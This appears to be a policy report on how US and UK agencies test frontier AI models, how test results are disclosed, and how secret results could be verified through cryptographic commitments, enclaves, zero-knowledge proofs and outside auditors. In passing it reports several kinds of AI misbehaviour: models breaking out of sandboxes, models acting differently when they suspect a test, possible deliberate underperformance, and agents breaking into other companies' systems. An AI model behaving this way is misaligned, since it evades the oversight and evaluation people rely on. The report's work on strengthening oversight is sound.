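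Later that month, the White House asked to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official as saying this was "because they’re American companies". On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the companies had withheld these models from UK AISI until then, it could still have tested the public versions, but too late to get a flaw fixed before customers started using them.

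On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access", including at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported.

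How much access Britain lost in the meantime is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, but according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan didn't list every model the institute was testing in October, so his statement doesn't establish that it had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September.

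Any interruption would also have reduced what Britain could share, because the institute can't warn the United States about a model it hasn't seen. Securing American systems first was a reasonable motive for the request, but delaying British testers also delays the discovery of any flaws they would have found. The August incidents show that British testers do find useful information about American models.

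Britain's access still depends on voluntary agreements with companies and on the goodwill of the US government. Asked about this in October, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else’s technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was. The institute doesn't need that goodwill to test models whose weights anyone can download. In a letter about the institute's new name (*Letter AI Security Institute*, published by the UK Parliament), the minister told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The American programme excludes open-weight models, so UK AISI's tests could cover models that the NSA's do not.

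## What the public is told about classified tests

Outsiders rarely read the record of a classified test. They hear about it from a line in a system card, an official's remark or a newspaper report, and have to infer what they can about the result from those few words. UK AISI's published reports, by comparison, show how much a state tester can reveal when its tasks are unclassified.

### A scale of disclosure

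Developers and agencies can reveal six kinds of thing about a test. The table lists them roughly from least to most.

| What the public gets | What a reader may infer | Known examples from classified tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, unless the author usually publishes something | Any decisions by NSA's director on covered frontier models |
| Word that a test took place | The tester had access to the model | NNSA's tests of Claude |
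| A general conclusion | Roughly how the test went, if the author would have written something else after a bad result | None |
| A score from an unclassified substitute test | How well the model does on similar tasks | None |
| A description of the safeguard that followed | The tester knew what to look for and shared some of it | NNSA's tests of Claude |
| A redacted report | The methods and results, apart from the deleted parts | None |

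NNSA's work on Claude appears twice because details can be released before a general conclusion. The public has a long description of the nuclear filter but no overall finding about Claude.

### What published statements reveal

When Axios reported the nuclear tests in November 2024, NNSA's Wendin Smith spoke of a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce nuclear or radiological risks. Smith gave a reason for testing without disclosing the results. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with NNSA to "assess our models for nuclear proliferation risks". A reader can infer from this that NNSA had access to Claude, but not how Claude responded to weapons questions. The published accuracy figure is for the filter, so it doesn't show how Claude responded either.

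The newest system cards contain little more about nuclear risk. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons are not a separate category, so the lack of a nuclear verdict does not indicate that a test went badly.

Statements about UK AISI are more frequent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute and two other organisations "tested the underlying model before release". This tells readers that the institute had access to the model, after Anthropic had withheld the previous version, Mythos 5.1, but not how dangerous the model is. The article also reports that Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, but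 doesn't report whether the testers agreed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes two sections to UK AISI's work, one on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and one on monitorability (how easily overseers can detect misbehaviour). OpenAI may have been able to give these subjects so much space because neither normally requires secret knowledge.

Anthropic's cards from September 2026 contain good examples of a general conclusion. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its determination that the model couldn't replace the company's researchers and wasn't greatly speeding up their work. The statement therefore doesn't cover weapons or cyberattacks, which the card discusses nearby, and it doesn't name the tester. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had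 used almost the same wording but named METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

"Consistent with" is a weak phrase. If a tester gave a model three easy tasks and it failed them all, the findings would be consistent with the model being harmless, but also with the tester having been unlucky or careless. Naming the tester makes the sentence stronger, because METR could publicly object if Anthropic misrepresented its work. NNSA's testers could complain to Anthropic privately, but would find it much harder to object publicly, because a correction might reveal something about the classified result.

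### A full report on an unclassified test

Governments can publish detailed test results about a dangerous model, as UK AISI did on 1 December 2026. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

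Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above roughly 78%, but they don't prove that it would always succeed. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would win 12 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies that the testers had the models' "cyber safeguards disabled", so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. Public accounts of NNSA's tests lack this detail. The institute also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models had done original security research of a kind it hadn't seen before. However, no human defenders were watching the network, so the findings are a floor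 for the models' skill but not for their chance of success against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre then called the performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. GCHQ may have much more detailed results from classified tests, but the centre didn't have to reveal any to publish this conclusion, because it could point to the institute's score.

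No developer or agency is known to have published a redacted report of a classified test. The closest document is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has a section on the scope of its redactions. A company decides what to redact from such a report, whereas officials would decide for a classified test. Redaction also wouldn't work for a set of questions that are secret only when taken together.

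### How far a sentence should move a reader

A developer might write that a classified test of its new model raised "no serious concerns". How reassuring this is depends on how likely the developer would have been to write the same thing if the test had gone badly.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Before reading the card, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the test went badly. She believes the developer would print the sentence 90% of the time after a good test and 10% of the time after a bad one. After she reads the sentence, her estimate should change to *bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*t*), where *b* is her starting estimate, and *s* and *t* are the chances of seeing the sentence after a bad test and a good test. That gives (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3%.

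A less careful developer might stop calling a concern "serious" once its engineers had added a filter, or the testers might have been allowed to tell the developer only part of the result. If the developer would print the sentence 60% of the time after a bad test, the reader's estimate falls only to 14%.

| What the reader sees | Chance of seeing it after a good test | Chance of seeing it after a bad test | Her new estimate that the test went badly |
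|---|---|---|---|
| "No serious concerns", from a careful developer | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| "No serious concerns", from a less careful developer | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| "Testing was completed" | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| No sentence, from the careful developer | 10% | 90% | 69% |

"Testing was completed" gives her no reason to change her 20% estimate, or any other estimate she might have started with, because the developer would be just as likely to publish it after a bad test as after a good one. Sam Altman's comment that the government's review of Astra had been "productive" is nearly as uninformative, because a review that uncovered a serious flaw would also have been productive.

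A developer's silence can be much more informative than this. If the careful developer nearly always reports good news, a card without the sentence should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 69%. But this works only if the reader knows the developer's reporting habits, and there are too few public statements about classified tests to establish them.

The calculation also covers only test results, and a model can do well in a test and still be dangerous. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

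### What the US government stopped publishing in 2026

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. By the afternoon of 11 May, the announcement page read "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and the link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately replied when asked why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

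The Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they were completing Executive Order 14409 (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times). This suggests that the officials were worried about announcing one testing scheme just before the president signed another, not that the page contained secrets or that the agreements had ended.

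According to the same report, in the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluations. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together".

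The sources may have been taking sides in this dispute, so their account of his motives should be read with some caution. The halt itself is better supported, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, also reported it. Two people familiar with CAISI's role confirmed that the tests were continuing. None of the reported reasons for the halt was that an earlier CAISI assessment had revealed something dangerous.

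If the halt was meant to last only until the agencies had implemented the order, it should have been short. The White House finished its testing framework by early August, but in late October it refused to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This was slightly too broad, because the centre had helped write October's advice on AI agents, and later in November NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift. But these documents cover methods and precautions, and by early December there was no public sign that the centre had resumed publishing assessments of particular models.

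The halt makes it harder to compare the American and British testers. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, and took this as evidence that the British institute was better at testing. That may be right, but the models came out in June, the month of the halt, and CAISI appears to have tested Mythos and Fable a few days before the government restricted them. CAISI may have found flaws that it didn't want the companies to attribute to it.

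### The case for silence

The invented example contains the best argument for saying nothing, which is the confirmation problem applied to a whole test instead of a single answer. If NNSA let developers announce only good results, every missing announcement would suggest a bad one. An agency that wants to keep a bad result secret therefore has to stay silent about good ones too.

Publishing a bad result also helps attackers choose a model. A finding that a model gives substantial help with weapon design would be especially useful to them if they could already download the weights or if the developer had no working filter. Developers submit their models voluntarily, so some might stop if agencies published unflattering results.

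Defence officials have also argued that adversaries could piece public facts together. In August 2026 the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years. Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. Harmless statements about AI tests, taken together, might similarly reveal information such as which subjects NNSA keeps returning to.

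The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, and two members of Congress argued that publication helps ensure that serious faults get fixed. Their argument also applies to AI tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about 74%, so officials had less to publish as well as a reason to withhold it. The weapons reports described particular faults in particular systems, which gives an adversary much more to piece together than a one-sentence conclusion about an AI model does.

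### Publishing conclusions without the details

The risk of publicising a flaw depends largely on timing. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a flaw that was fixed before the report was published. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and found that an early version without OpenAI's external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. When SecureBio published its account on 2 December, the weakness it disclosed to potential attackers no longer existed in that form. SecureBio wasn't protecting state secrets, but a state agency could also test, repair and release a model before publishing its findings.

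A general conclusion also reveals very little about the secrets behind it, because a single verdict on several hundred questions doesn't reveal the answer to any one of them. Regular verdicts on slightly different versions of a model could reveal more, so an agency would have to limit how often it gave them.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which federal researchers crash cars and publish the data. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the AP that officials should publicly explain decisions of "immense public consequence". Some critics worried that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, which would be easier if nobody published them.

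On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its limits on access to AI models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they wanted an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". A test report could follow the same format, with one of a few predefined conclusions in the unclassified part.

Before seeing any results, the agency would have to commit to publishing a conclusion for every model on a fixed date, such as a month after release. Otherwise readers would again treat silence as bad news. A developer that couldn't fix a serious flaw by that date would face an awkward announcement, but its customers would have good reason to want one. NNSA could do all this without publicly grading any individual answer, unless the Energy Department's classification guides already forbid even a one-word verdict.

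## Ways to check a secret result

Even if an agency published a one-word verdict on every model it tested, readers would have to trust that each verdict was correct. Several cryptographic methods can reduce the need for that trust, and outside experts could check some things that cryptography can't. Researchers have tried the cryptographic methods on unclassified tests, but no public record shows an agency using one in a classified test.

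Suppose an agency announces that a model completed 31% of the tasks in a secret cyber test, well below its limit of 50%. How reassuring this is depends on four questions:

- Did the agency test the model that the developer released? The developer may have gone on training it afterwards.
- Did the agency run the test as described? Its testers may have skipped tasks or cut the model's time short.
- Did it report the true score? The model may really have completed 55% of the tasks.
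- Was the test any good? The tasks may have had little to do with attacking a real network.

| Method | Same model as released? | Run as described? | True score? | Good test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint (commitment) | Yes, if the released model's fingerprint matches | Shows only that nobody changed the questions later | Shows only that nobody changed the score later | No |
| Sealed hardware (secure enclave) | Yes, if the public service also runs in one | Yes, for the automated steps | Yes, if software does the marking | No |
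| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for public answers that come with a proof | Yes, for the calculations it covers | Yes, if software does the marking | No |
| Repeat by cleared outsiders | Only if they get both versions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Calibrated unclassified substitute | Yes, because anyone can test the public version | No | Only large errors would show | Only as good as the secret test |

### Fingerprints published in advance

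A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. An agency could use this to commit itself to a result without revealing it:

1. Before the test, it publishes fingerprints of the questions, the marking rules and the model's weights.
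2. After the test, it publishes a fingerprint of the score.
3. Later, it gives the files to an auditor with a clearance, who recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the published ones.

Each fingerprint must include a random number. Without one, if the test has 500 tasks, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each of the 501 possible scores and see which one matched. A spy with a suspected copy of the test set could also fingerprint it, and a match would confirm that it was genuine. To prevent this, the agency adds a long random number *r* to each file *x* and publishes H(*x*, *r*) instead of H(*x*), where H is the hash function. If *r* has 256 bits, a guesser would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for every possible score. The agency keeps *r* secret until it opens the file to the auditor. It uses a new *r* for each file, because otherwise two models with the same score would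 have the same fingerprint.

An auditor can check a secret result without seeing all the test material. The agency can build a fingerprint as a tree of smaller ones and open only chosen parts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this technique for proofs about AI models. An auditor could pick 30 of the 500 tasks at random and mark the model's answers again. If the testers had marked 10% of the tasks wrongly, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰).

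A fingerprint can't show that the score was accurate when the agency recorded it. An agency could also run a test five times, fingerprint every result and disclose only the one it liked. A public log that numbers each fingerprint would make this harder, because the auditor could ask to see the other four results, but it wouldn't reveal a run that the agency never logged.

Matching the tested model to the released one can be difficult because testers often want a model with reduced safeguards. If the developer trained the refusals into the weights, the two files will have different fingerprints even when nobody has done anything wrong, so the auditor would need evidence of how the developer made one from the other. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover filters or tools, which can change what the public version can do.

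### Secret questions and secret weights in one sealed computer

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. It could let an agency put secret questions to a model without seeing the weights, while the developer learns nothing about the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how this works:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
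2. When the enclave starts, the chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the list. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the tester each compare the list with the software they agreed to run. If the software is open source, they can rebuild it themselves and check that the fingerprints match.
4. Each of them sends in its secrets over an encrypted connection. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that never leaves it.
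5. Once both have approved the test code, the enclave runs it and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on. It then shuts down.

Developers may not want to reveal the code that runs their model, and the tester can't safely approve code that might copy the questions out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting either side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

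The nonprofit OpenMined, whose PySyft software manages these steps, first tried the method on AI chips in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions, so neither side put a real secret at risk. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

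In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues added a public record. Their enclave signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes it in a log. Users can later talk to the model in another enclave, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the log. This is one of the few designs that connect a test result to the model people use.

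They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the enclave. The team also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. In a test for danger, a gap like that could make a model look safer than it is.

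CAISI began its own work with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research agreement on evaluating AI when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, and gives national security as one possible reason. The announcement doesn't mention a classified test or report a trial. It gives AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what the research might help measure, so CAISI may plan to use the method mainly on commercial data.

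The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place that summer, without CAISI. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it keeps private. The evaluation institute AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers. The participants published no scores in their technical report, so the trial shows only that the procedure can work.

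The testers still had to trust Google more than the method's name, "double-blind", suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because some was proprietary, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses, and AVERI accepted them for the trial, but an agency with nuclear questions probably wouldn't.

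Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest using double-blind evaluations for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. A classified test would need an enclave on a classified network, where the agency could run the verification service itself. The developer would gain some protection against an official copying its model, protection it doesn't have when it hands over the weights. But a foreign intelligence service can attack hardware in ways that most criminals can't, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves. The agency would rely on a commercial chip to keep the developer's software from leaking the agency's questions.

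Size is another obstacle, because the largest models need many chips working together, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that enclaves on AI chips needed more research before governments could rely on them for this kind of check. The check also can't yet be linked to the released model, because the main developers don't offer attestation through their public services, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

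### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It then writes the model's work as equations between whole numbers, runs the model and keeps every intermediate value. The checker tests the equations with random challenges, which is far quicker than repeating the calculation. Xia and colleagues explain that one common method checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a developer who cheated would almost certainly fail one of them.

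Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. The prototype proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

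A modest test is feasible at these speeds. If it had 500 questions of 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, it would come to 500,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove them in about 76 minutes, and checking the proofs would take another 2.4 hours. The earlier system would have needed 298 days.

Other systems make different compromises:

- Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them.
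- A developer can use *zkLLMPoT* (2026) to prove that a model reaches a claimed result on questions that an auditor chose, which is close to what a test needs. It takes about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, but the proof covers only some of the model's operations.
- The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. It checks only selected paths through the model and reveals some of the weights to the checker.

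FlashProve's limits would matter in a classified test. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, while a cyber test can run for hours. The proof hides the weights but not the question or the answer, so only someone with a clearance could check it. In principle a proof can hide the questions too, but Anthropic didn't build FlashProve to do that.

The proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks its top-scoring token. Public services normally use other arithmetic, and small differences add up over a long answer. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model, and none matched its choices at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version to prove that its public model was the one an agency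 had tested. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in Claude.

In a nuclear test, a proof can show that a model produced a particular answer about a weapon component, but it can't verify the score. The score depends on a scientist's opinion of the answer, which nobody can write as equations. Software can often mark a cyber test by checking whether the model reached a protected file, but a complete proof would still have to cover the practice network as well as the model.

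### Repeating the test with cleared outsiders

None of the cryptographic methods shows that a test is valid. An agency could ask a model 500 irrelevant questions inside a secure enclave, attach a correct proof to each answer, and publish an accurately calculated score that didn't measure the danger. The methods also can't show whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the model had been made to perform below its ability in tests. An expert in the subject has to review the questions and answers.

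The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors for NSA's benchmark. The Defense Department would designate them from federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work for government sponsors. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

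These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so the government wouldn't have to build a new institution. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They would be less independent of NSA, because the Defense Department funds them and NSA is part of that department. A centre that hoped to renew its contract might hesitate to criticise the agency's benchmark. The proposal therefore addresses worries about developers' influence better than it addresses the complaint that NSA both sets the standard and applies it. A centre with a different sponsor would help, as would a rule that its reports go to someone outside the Defense Department, although the law determines who can demand such reports.

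Assessors could repeat a test by giving the same questions to the same model, which would show whether NSA had followed its procedure and reported the score correctly. Or they could write their own questions, which would also help show whether NSA's questions were good. Suppose each side writes 200 tasks of equal difficulty and the model can do half of such tasks. Chance alone would often separate the two scores by several percentage points, and a difference of up to about 10 points would be unremarkable (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.098). A difference of 25 points would mean that the two tests measured different things or that one team had drawn out more of the model's ability.

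For nuclear questions, an easier check would be to have a weapons scientist from another laboratory grade the same answers without seeing NNSA's grades. The score would deserve little confidence if the two scientists often disagreed. Even if they agreed, they might both miss the same errors, since American weapons scientists learn from much the same secret record.

Repeating a test takes time as well as money. The assessors would have to finish within the executive order's 30 days unless developers agreed to a longer period. They could instead check a sample of models after release, which wouldn't prevent a bad decision but could still help improve the benchmark.

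### Unclassified tests as a substitute

An agency could also build an unclassified test that predicts the results of the secret one. It would give both tests to a series of models, work out how the scores relate, and publish the unclassified test. Anyone could then run it on a newly released model and estimate the secret score. No agency has published a test calibrated in this way.

The estimate would be rough. Suppose an agency has given both tests to ten models and fitted a straight line, and the secret scores typically lie about 5 points from it. For a new model with an average score on the public test, the 95% range for its secret score would extend about 12 points either way. For a model that scored well above all ten, the range would be wider, and the straight line might no longer hold. People most want to know about the newest models, which may score that high.

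A good fit could also be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Even a test of French grammar might predict scores on a secret cyber test across several generations of models. The agency would learn more by comparing models of similar general ability. If the models that did better on the substitute also did better on the secret test, the substitute would probably be measuring the right skill.

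Publishing the substitute would gradually make it less reliable, because test questions often end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. A model that had seen the answers would look more dangerous than it was, unless its developer had trained it to fail. The agency could keep most of the questions private and test models in an enclave like the one AVERI used, which would be much easier to approve for unclassified questions than for nuclear secrets.

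The calibration would be sensitive too, because anyone who had it and a model's public score could estimate the model's secret score. The agency could instead publish a single cut-off, the public score below which it had never seen a worrying secret result. Developers could use this to decide which models to submit for classified testing. However, the cut-off would be unreliable if the secret test was poor.

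## Who can scrutinize classified testing

An agency can refuse to let outside experts repeat its classified tests, but it has much less freedom to refuse a congressional committee, an auditor or its own inspector general, and a judge can order it to release a document. These overseers' powers predate AI testing, so they don't need a new law to examine a classified test. It's harder to find out whether they have examined one, partly because their own work on secret subjects is often secret.

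### What each overseer may see and compel

| Overseer | What it may see | What it may compel | Known use on AI testing by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Secret work of NSA and the other intelligence agencies | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Letters from individual members |
| Armed services committees | Secret work of the Defense Department, including NSA, and of NNSA | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Letters from individual members |
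| Energy, commerce and science committees | The Energy Department's civilian work, and CAISI | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | None known |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, including secret ones | Records, by suing the agency, with an exception for intelligence | Tests of four public chatbots |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Documents from companies, by subpoena | None known |
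| US federal courts | Records in a lawsuit, in private if necessary | Release of records that an agency wrongly withheld | Protect Democracy's lawsuit, with no known ruling |
| The press | What sources reveal and agencies release | Nothing beyond what any citizen can request | Reports on CAISI, the framework and NSA |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Secret work of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 | Information, unless a minister vetoes it | None known |
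| House of Commons select committees | Mostly unclassified material | Witnesses and papers, though ministers often decide in practice | A letter about access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Information tribunal (UK) | Withheld records, in closed session | Release, unless an absolute exemption applies | None known |

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to see classified information, though their staff do. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. These committees also help decide what NSA may spend, so the agency has good reason to answer their questions even though it could argue that testing a company's product isn't an intelligence activity.

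A subpoena normally needs the support of a committee's chair or a majority of its members. Members of the minority party can write letters but usually can't force anyone to reply. If an official defies a subpoena, the committee can sue or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. A lawsuit may take years, and prosecution is unlikely when the official was following the president's instructions. Congress's control of agency budgets is often more effective.

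Executive Order 14409 makes oversight harder by dividing the cyber tests between Treasury, NSA and CISA, which answer to different committees. A committee's name also does not always show which agencies it oversees. The armed services committees handle most of NNSA's weapons work, although NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but in the House its parent institute answers mainly to the science committee. A committee that wanted a model's results from both nuclear and cyber tests might have to get some of them from another committee.

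GAO can audit the agencies even though the order gives it no role, an omission Hickok objects to. Its auditors can hold clearances, and it can sue an agency for most records. The exception is records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which could protect some of NSA's work. GAO could begin with Treasury's and CISA's part of the scheme. GAO's tests of chatbots in spring 2026 show that it has staff who can assess a model's safeguards.

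Inspectors general may be the best placed, since they work inside the agencies and can read the test records. The NSA, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department each have one. An employee who thinks a tester has hidden a bad result can also complain to an inspector general without leaking anything. The Defense Secretary can block an audit by his department's inspector general if he decides that national security requires it, but Congress must then be told why. Trump dismissed that department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

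Journalists have uncovered more about American testing in 2026 than any official overseer has made public. They can't compel anyone to talk, so they depend on people who take risks to speak to them. The two former officials who were sources for the November report on CAISI's new arrangement with the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

### What lawmakers asked in 2026

Most congressional inquiries about AI in 2026 went to the companies. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI on 10 August how it monitors agents during tests, and 22 asked Anthropic about its safety protocols. They also wanted Congress to hold hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened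 an investigation of OpenAI. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

These inquiries could reveal a lot about how developers test, but little about how agencies test. Developers may not know the results of classified tests on their models, and an employee with a clearance can't discuss them in an open hearing.

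The government received fewer questions. MeriTalk reports that the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August gave it 30 days to explain its policy on restricting access to models. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and thought it would push customers towards Chinese models. No reply appears to be public. The senators included Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. If he had to ask what the policy was, the administration had probably not explained it well even to people entitled to hear its secret parts. He may also have wanted an answer he could quote in public.

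That letter didn't mention that CAISI had stopped publishing reports on particular models. In August, Congress started asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article doesn't name the members who asked or report an answer.

Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, not just write letters, when they take control of both houses in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. The House may also have a special committee on AI, which could examine the cyber scheme as a whole, but some future chairs are reportedly lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

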